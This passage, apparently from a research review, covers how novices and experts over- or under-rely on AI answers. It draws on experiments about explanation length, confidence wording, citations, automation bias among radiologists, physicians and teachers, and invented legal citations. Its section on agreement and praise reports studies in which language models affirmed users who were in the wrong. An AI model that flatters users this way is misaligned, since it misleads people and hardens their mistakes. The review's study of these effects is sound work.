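A second experiment varied the length of the explanation and the confidence of its wording separately. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right from wrong. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading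 shallowly and using length as a cue. A long answer may also look complete, as the list of five diagnoses may have to the radiologists.

Wording also had a strong effect. Participants were least confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure". People treat these phrases as a sign of how much the speaker knows, as they would in conversation, but in this experiment the researchers had told the models which phrase to use regardless of the models' actual confidence.

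The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers were no more accurate, however, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants departed from the model's answer 18% of the time. In those cases they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Wording that matches the model's confidence is therefore most useful to readers who can ask someone else.

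### Citations

A citation suggests that an answer has evidence the reader could look up, and many readers seem to trust the answer without looking. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) summarises earlier findings that adding a citation can raise trust even when the source is irrelevant. In that research, about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations did not support the answer, and people who opened such a source trusted the answer much less.

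Part of the problem is getting people to open the source. In a pilot study, Sohn and colleagues gave participants trivia answers, half of them wrong, with a button for viewing the source. Participants opened the source 30% of the time when the answer was stated plainly and 70% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure". After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers whose source supported them and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

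The pilot had only six participants. Its figures imply that they adopted nearly every answer when they hadn't opened its source and the source was unrelated, but only about 62% when the unopened source supported the answer. This is odd, because they would have had little way to tell the two kinds of source apart. The study is therefore only weak evidence that expressed doubt can prompt people to check. Even a source that supports an answer shows only that someone else has made the same claim, and a novice may lack the knowledge to judge whether that person is reliable.

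### Agreement and praise

People also tend to rate an answer more highly when it takes their side. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much, became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

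They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. When the model flattered them, they also trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Flattery also made them surer that they had been in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts.

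Cheng and colleagues suggest that people find validation rewarding because it supports their good opinion of themselves and doesn't require them to change. Validation can also be hard to recognise. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply has a neutral, analytical tone and never states that the user was right. Participants described flattering and critical models as objective equally often.

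In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but its flattery changed their view of the conflict as much as flattery they thought came from a person.

The size of the preference is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In the live chats, the critical model had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Users may have rated it lower partly because they disliked being condemned. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so the flattering model may sometimes have been right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that people prefer a bad answer, because the forum had already judged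 those writers to be in the wrong.

### What the reader tells the model

Novices can also go wrong before the model answers, by leaving out information it needs. A trial at Oxford shows both problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

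When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Part of the loss happened because participants left out relevant information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations examined. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, so roughly half of the fall from 95% to under 35% happened during the conversation, and the other half happened when participants left that condition out of their final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were relevant. Participants named about 1.3, of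 which just under 40% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

These models are now old, and a better one could recover some of the first loss by asking more questions. A doctor who hears about a sudden headache will ask about a stiff neck, even if the patient doesn't mention it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that gathering information is the main weakness of language models that advise patients directly, because they may not look for a missing warning sign or wait for enough information before making a judgement. Tests that supply a complete case history can't reveal this weakness.

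The way a patient describes their symptoms can also change the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of OpenAI's health product, launched in January 2026, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation changed were 11.7 times higher when the scenario mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. No patients took part, but a real patient might well mention that their husband thinks it's nothing, and would have no way of knowing that the remark had affected the answer.

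Even good advice can be hard to act on. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply to a vague question about dizziness that combined self-care tips, emergency warnings and a request for more information. Each part was reasonable, but a lay reader would struggle to tell which to act on first. Someone who then stays at home when they should have gone to hospital may have judged the reply's accuracy correctly but acted on the wrong part.

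### When a cue is worth following

Readers who can't check an answer can reasonably go by cues, just as people who can't assess a plumber's work consider whether the plumber seems sure and can explain the problem. Good prose was once a useful cue because right answers had it more often, and a phrase that appears more often in wrong answers can be just as useful. Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and "I'm not sure" appears in 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In 100 answers, the phrase would appear in 19, of which 12 would be wrong. A reader who checked only those 19 would find 12 of the 30 errors, while a reader who checked 19 answers at random would find about six.

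The cue must also give the reader new information. The longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did not, since people judged no better with them. A cue is more useful if it is hard to produce when the answer is wrong. For example, a model can't easily link a false claim to a reputable page that supports it, although the link helps only readers who open it.

Honest wording can help readers only to a limited extent, because a model can be confidently wrong. If readers could see the models' internal confidence exactly, their d′ would rise from about 0.3 to about 1. That would be a large improvement, but their d′ would still be less than half that of the hypothetical expert in the previous section.

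People do sometimes choose sensible cues. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants judged statements partly by whether they came from an expert or a layperson, and decorative pictures did not affect their judgements. People can also resist bad advice on a subject they know something about, and most adults know enough about quarrels to judge advice on them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants wrote a message to the other person in a conflict. Half of those who had read a flattering reply still apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

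Ordinary users also catch some factual errors in conversation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies while 77 people used it to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who were less affected by the errors tended to read the task carefully first, check the reply, and edit what they had pasted, while those who were more affected copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot. This doesn't show that careful reading caused the better results, since careful people may differ in other ways. But someone summarising an article can compare the summary with the text, which takes effort more than expertise.

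Some of the participants who adopted the chatbot's errors had been suspicious at first. They asked the chatbot a follow-up question and accepted its answer, even though a search engine was available on the same screen.

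## Why experts miss errors they could have caught

Lawyers know how to look up a case, but some have filed briefs that cite cases a model invented. Readers can use their knowledge to catch an error only if they apply it to the answer. The hypothetical expert from an earlier section, who rejects 80% of wrong answers, was checking every answer. If this expert gets busy, checks only half the answers and accepts the rest, they reject only 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, they adopt 18 errors instead of 6, although they know as much as before.

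Many such failures are cases of automation bias, in which people defer too readily to a machine. Researchers first described it in aviation and later among doctors who use diagnostic software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' reasoning (Sánchez, 2026).

### How a wrong suggestion gets past an expert

People who make an estimate tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes two experiments that found this in professionals. In one, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced their choice. In the other, estate agents saw listings whose prices the researchers had altered. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they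 swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. A model's answer can also act as an anchor, and it is harder to dismiss than a dice roll because it is usually informative.

Checking also takes time, and Sánchez suggests that how much depends on the task. A doctor can look directly at a suspicious spot that software has marked on an image, but checking a diagnosis written by a model may take nearly as much reasoning as making one from scratch. The reviewed trials did not test this hypothesis.

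Checking one legal citation takes little time, but checking all of them can take hours. Suppose a chatbot invents one citation in 200 and each takes two minutes to look up. A lawyer would then spend nearly seven hours, on average, to find each invented one. That time may still be worth spending, since a court can fine the lawyer for an invented citation, but almost every check will seem to have been unnecessary.

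Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. The total had been 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025). New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

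The recent figures will probably rise somewhat, because Charlotin seems to have found many older cases later. Excluding the 1,390 cases from 2026, the database now has 944 from earlier years, well above the 690 known in mid-December 2025. The database also can't show how often lawyers fail to check. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and some of the parties it includes were representing themselves.

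An AI's good record gives experts another reason to stop looking closely. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it. They evidently had the skill to find most of these cancers, but often missed them when the AI marked nothing. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

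Experts may also lose skills they don't use. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop.

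Finally, experts may check less when they feel someone else shares the responsibility. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which three lawyers were responsible for a brief with invented authorities. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but did not fine the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. A lawyer in this position has little time to check the citations and may assume that colleagues already have.

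Experts can miss these errors without trusting AI more than they trust people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. To measure the effect of an AI label, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

### The Greek grading experiment

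*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the grade. A list marked each of the five parts of the student's answer as correct or incorrect, so the teachers needed little subject knowledge to work out the right grade.

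The suggested grade was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five parts were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was correct and the fair grade was 2. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured the absolute difference between it and the fair grade, which they called the grading fairness gap.

| Suggested grade of 5 was | Fair grade | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
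|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.4) |

When a grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the remaining gap by 0.302 points, which is 22% of the average gap of 1.386 for grades labelled as a colleague's. The raw difference is smaller, at 0.200 points or 14%, because the average gap under the AI label was 1.586.

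The two figures differ because the larger one comes from a regression, which compares teachers who are similar in other respects. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but in any one experiment they will differ somewhat by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maths teachers have a gap of 1 with a colleague's grade, humanities teachers have a gap of 2, and the AI label adds 0.3 to both. If 45% of the colleague group teach maths, its average gap is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.55. If 55% of the AI group teach maths, its average gap is 0.55 × 1.3 + 0.45 × 2.3 = 1.75. The raw difference is 0.20, even though the label added 0.30 for every teacher.

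In the real data, comparing teachers within the same field and county raised the estimate from 0.20 to 0.26. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and how leniently they graded a practice exercise raised it to 0.30. Chance could easily produce such a shift in groups of this size. The adjusted figure is a reasonable best estimate, but the 22% depends on the adjustment.

The errors that remained under both labels also matter more than the label itself. Even when the harsh grade came from a colleague, the average gap was nearly half the original three-point error. Anchoring on the suggested 5 is a likely reason, but the experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the gap the 5 caused. Some teachers may also have thought the five parts deserved unequal weight.

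For lenient grades, the AI label made no statistically significant difference. This result alone is weak evidence that the label had no effect, because the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a separate test found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the difference to people interpreting strictness in an AI as competence but not giving a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt.

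The evidence for that explanation comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. After grading, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. For harsh grades, the path through perceived ability accounted for 0.218 points, or 73% of the 0.300-point effect in the main analysis, and the path through responsibility accounted for 0.143 points, or 47%. The percentages total more than 100% because the researchers analysed each perception separately and the perceptions overlap. The other three paths were not significant. For lenient grades, all five paths were significant and negative, so low opinions of the AI led teachers to correct its grade more.

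This analysis is the weakest part of the study. Teachers rated the grader after deciding what to do with its grade, so some who had left a harsh grade alone may have rated the AI as able to justify their decision. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. If teachers deferred more to graders they considered able, this lower perceived ability should have reduced deference to the AI in the harsh version too. The researchers instead say the AI label raised perceived ability in that version, which is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings.

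The harsh AI grade had the most influence on teachers whom a school would expect to be less deferential. The label's effect was 0.46 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 among those who rated their technological skills highly and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those less confident with technology and those in science and mathematics. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these comparisons are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

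### When physicians receive wrong advice

Correcting the Greek grades required only arithmetic. Medical experiments have tested whether experts also defer when the task draws on years of training. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed AI a good record, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

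| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drops in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the left-hand column shows accuracy with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% on their own, for example, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The experiment also included far more wrong suggestions than a system in clinical use would make, as Sánchez points out, and no patient depended on the ratings.

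Experience gave more protection in some later studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false findings as clear without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear both times. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with risk estimates from a language model. They chose the right next step for 84% of patients when the estimate was sound and 67% when it was deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell significantly among early-stage trainees but stayed stable among advanced ones.

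The contrast was even sharper in a small study of autism diagnosis. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians software that underlined relevant behaviours in a child's records and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The reported percentages imply that this comparison includes only ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. When the suggestion was correct, the trained clinicians were right 56% of the time, so they may simply have largely ignored the suggestions.

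*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered written advice from GPT-4o, while the rest could consult advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

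The loss on the three flawed cases was probably about 28 points, twice the 14-point loss across all six, assuming the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. As in the mammography experiment, however, the comparison is with good advice, so part of the difference is help that the second group never received. A third group without AI would have shown how much the flawed advice worsened physicians' performance.

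Physicians may also fail to learn that an AI is wrong even when they have the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

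The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others, and concluded that the drug worked better in the first group. Their own choices helped create that impression. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group received the drug. The feedback was accurate, but a physician who looked only at total recoveries would think it confirmed the labels. To discover the mistake, the physicians had to compare recovery rates among treated patients across the two groups.

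### Skill with AI is not enough

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland had about 500 people answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them using ChatGPT. Participants also estimated how well they had done, and the researchers offered extra pay for accurate estimates. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025) reports that ChatGPT improved people's results, but its users overestimated how well they had done. Those with more AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and how to use it, overestimated their results more.

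Normally the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most, but that pattern disappeared among the ChatGPT users. One likely reason is that most of them rarely sent more than one prompt per question. They often pasted in the question and accepted the answer, so they learned little about which questions they had got wrong. People who knew more about AI may have trusted the tool more, perhaps because it had worked well for them before.

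The study measured skill with AI, not knowledge of law or logic, so it doesn't show that subject experts are overconfident. Its findings are consistent with the Greek result, in which teachers who were confident with technology deferred more to the harsh AI grade. In the Pakistani trial, physicians who had taken a course on AI were still susceptible to bad advice. The course may have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

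### Answering first

If a suggestion becomes an anchor, experts could write down their own answer before seeing it. A teacher who had already written 8 would notice that the suggested 5 was different and have to decide between them. Answering first also makes experts use their knowledge on every case, even when the model's answer looks fine. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI and investigate any disagreement, but presents this as an untested proposal.

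The dermatologists described at the start classified each set of images before seeing the AI's advice, and mostly kept their first answers, right or wrong. After seeing the advice, they corrected 139 errors and made 82 new ones. No comparison group saw the advice first, so these figures can't show whether answering first protected them from bad advice or made them ignore good advice.

Experts who answer first also lose most of the time the AI might have saved them, so answering first makes most sense when errors are serious and the model is not much more accurate than the expert. But with a written first answer, a hospital could later check how often its doctors switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Sánchez similarly suggests that hospitals evaluate rates of disagreement with AI as a possible safety measure.

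### Whether warnings help

Warnings take much less effort than answering first. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested them in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified imaginary tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI helped them with 60 samples but kept making the same kind of error, and they then classified 25 samples alone. The participants in the first experiment were university students, not medical experts, but the instructions gave them all the information they needed. Like the Greek teachers, they could have caught the errors.

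In the first experiment, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's kind of error when they later worked alone. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced this repetition. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than this group.

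A warning can make readers check more carefully, or it can make them reject more answers, right and wrong alike. It could have the first effect on the busy expert at the start of this section, who checks only half the answers. If the warning led this expert to check them all, they would reject 80% of the wrong answers, up from 40%, but only 10% of the right ones, up from 5%. Their discernment (d′ in signal detection) would rise from about 1.4 to 2.1. Novices who can't tell right answers from wrong ones have no unused knowledge to apply, so the warning would mostly make them more suspicious.

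The experiments by Vicente and Matute can't fully separate careful checking from general suspicion. Participants did better without the AI, so someone who ignored every suggestion would have improved as much as someone who checked each one carefully. Ignoring the AI would be a much worse strategy if the AI were more accurate than they were. Vicente and Matute also cite research by Kim and Song in which people accepted fewer suggestions after being told that an AI was 80% accurate or that it had a 20% error rate, as one would expect if they had become more suspicious. A better test would count both the right and the wrong suggestions people reject after a warning.

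Warnings may help even less when there is no single error to catch. Requarth describes a study in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with an AI that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions shifted towards those in its suggestions, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. An expert who rejected every bad sentence might still change their view of which questions matter.

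Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just be told that AI can be wrong. The researchers are developing a training course for teachers based on this idea. In principle, specific instructions should help more than general warnings. For example, teachers could be told to count the correct answers before looking at the suggested grade. In the Greek experiment, this would have exposed both the harsh and the lenient errors without giving teachers any reason to reject a correct grade.

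## When experts trust a model too little

An expert who checks an answer carefully can still reject it when it is right. The dermatologists described at the start made 1,953 decisions in which either their first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. Always following the advice would have made them right in 71% of these decisions, but they ended up right in only 32%. Küper and colleagues had told them that the AI was 80% accurate. Across all the images, their own first answers were right only 63% of the time, though they probably didn't know this.

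### How much weight advice deserves

When answers are numbers, researchers can measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer expects a repair to cost $100,000, a model estimates $150,000, and the engineer settles on $110,000. The engineer has closed $10,000 of the $50,000 gap, which gives the model's advice a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. The dermatologists, who rated each lesion on a scale from benign to malignant, gave the AI an average weight of about 0.1.

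The best weight depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose that neither the person nor the model tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let P be the person's typical error and M the model's, both measured as standard deviations. The square of a typical error is its variance. If the person gives the model a weight of w, the error variance of the final estimate is

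(1 − w)² × P² + w² × M²

This is smallest when

w = P² / (P² + M²)

The best weight on the model is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the person's and the model's error variances. If the model's typical error is 5, an expert whose own typical error is 10 should give it a weight of 100/125 = 0.80. A novice whose typical error is 20 should give it 400/425 = 0.94. The table shows the typical error of each person's final answer at different weights.

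| Weight on the model | Expert's final error | Novice's final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.94 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An expert who gives the model a weight of only 0.2 ends with an error of about 8.1, while a novice who adopts the model's answer ends with an error of 5. The expert has to give the model a weight of more than 0.6 to beat that novice. Giving the model too little weight can add more than five points to this expert's error, while giving it too much adds at most half a point.

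The expert's own estimate adds less when its errors are correlated with the model's. An expert and a model that have learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes, and averaging their estimates won't cancel them. With a correlation of 0.5, the expert in the example can do no better than adopt the model's answer unchanged.

Rare but grave errors are a better reason for caution. Suppose the model's typical error is 5 in most answers, but one answer in 25 is off by 50 in either direction. Its overall typical error rises to about 11, and the expert's best fixed weight for the model falls from 0.80 to 0.45. But the expert can do better than use a fixed weight. The expert's estimates normally differ from the model's by about 11, so the expert can notice a gap of 50, set that answer aside and keep giving the others a weight of 0.8. A novice's estimates normally differ from the model's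 by about 21, so a novice would find the grave error harder to spot. The calculation only minimises the average squared error, so it understates how much checking is worthwhile if such an error could kill a patient.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

People resisted better advice from algorithms long before language models existed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe a review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Experts and lay people still often preferred the human forecasts.

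Later experiments complicated these findings. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When lay people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people.

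Experts, by contrast, gave all advice little weight, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. The researchers recruited 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the American government, and 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice came from people, but the lay people forecast better when it came from an algorithm because they made more use of it.

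The evidence for this loss of accuracy is fairly thin, since it comes from only three events. One was sanctions over a cyber attack, which the advice gave a 12% chance. The sanctions happened, so ignoring the advice could have helped. The professionals also differed from the lay people in other ways. For example, nearly all the professionals were men. But the result is plausible. Tetlock found that experience adds little accuracy in long-term political forecasting, so the professionals probably had little reason to discount the advice so heavily.

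The professionals discounted advice from people as well as from the algorithm, which suggests that they were too confident in themselves. Another experiment supports this explanation. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. Lay people also underused good advice. In a further test, they gave a weight of only 0.34 to an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates, although Logg and colleagues calculate that they should have adopted its answer.

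Experts can be open to AI answers when they have no answer of their own to defend. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated answers to difficult questions about their own patients. The models' answers received a median of 4 out of 5 both when the physicians knew the source and when they didn't, though the questions differed between the two stages. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, academics and clergy with expertise in ethics valued language models' advice as highly as a human expert's.

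### Trials with physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and half had only the reference works. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, and the researchers estimate that it did 16 percentage points better than the physicians without it.

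The trial can't show that doctors ignore good advice, though many readers took it as proof that they do. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians used the chatbot however they liked. Some physicians may never have received its best answer, so they had no chance to reject it. The scoring also rewarded complete answers, which a model can easily produce. The estimate for GPT-4 alone is uncertain too, because it comes from only three runs through the cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead is 2 to 30 points. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* also points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

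In a second trial from the same period, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients rather than diagnose them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, according to the surgical review. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain part of the gain.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the earlier diagnostic cases with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. A facilitator showed the physicians how to paste the whole case into the model. The model gave its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. Physicians who saw the model's assessment first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw any advice and 82% afterwards. A separate control group would have been a stronger baseline, because some physicians might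 have improved just by looking at the case again.

This trial also compared physicians who saw the model's assessment first with those who answered first. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the model's assessment first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first may protect experts from a bad model, but here the model was usually right. The transcripts also suggested that the model's supposedly independent assessment leaned towards the physician's answer when the model had already been given that answer. If so, the physicians who answered first received advice that was more likely to share their errors.

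A newer trial gives a clearer measure of underreliance because everyone in the AI group saw the model's suggestions. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult kidney cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. The doctors used good advice far more often than the dermatologists had, but they corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 answers in which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right.

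| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The last trial scored only the diagnosis, so its percentages are not comparable with those from the other trials. Doctors with AI scored about halfway between unaided doctors and GPT-5. Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This figure doesn't measure how often doctors resisted wrong suggestions, because the 69 seem to be all the right first answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

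Reluctance to take advice also varies with the profession and the task. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a gullet condition, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were the most reluctant to follow the AI. By contrast, the participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* were mostly nurses, and they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw.

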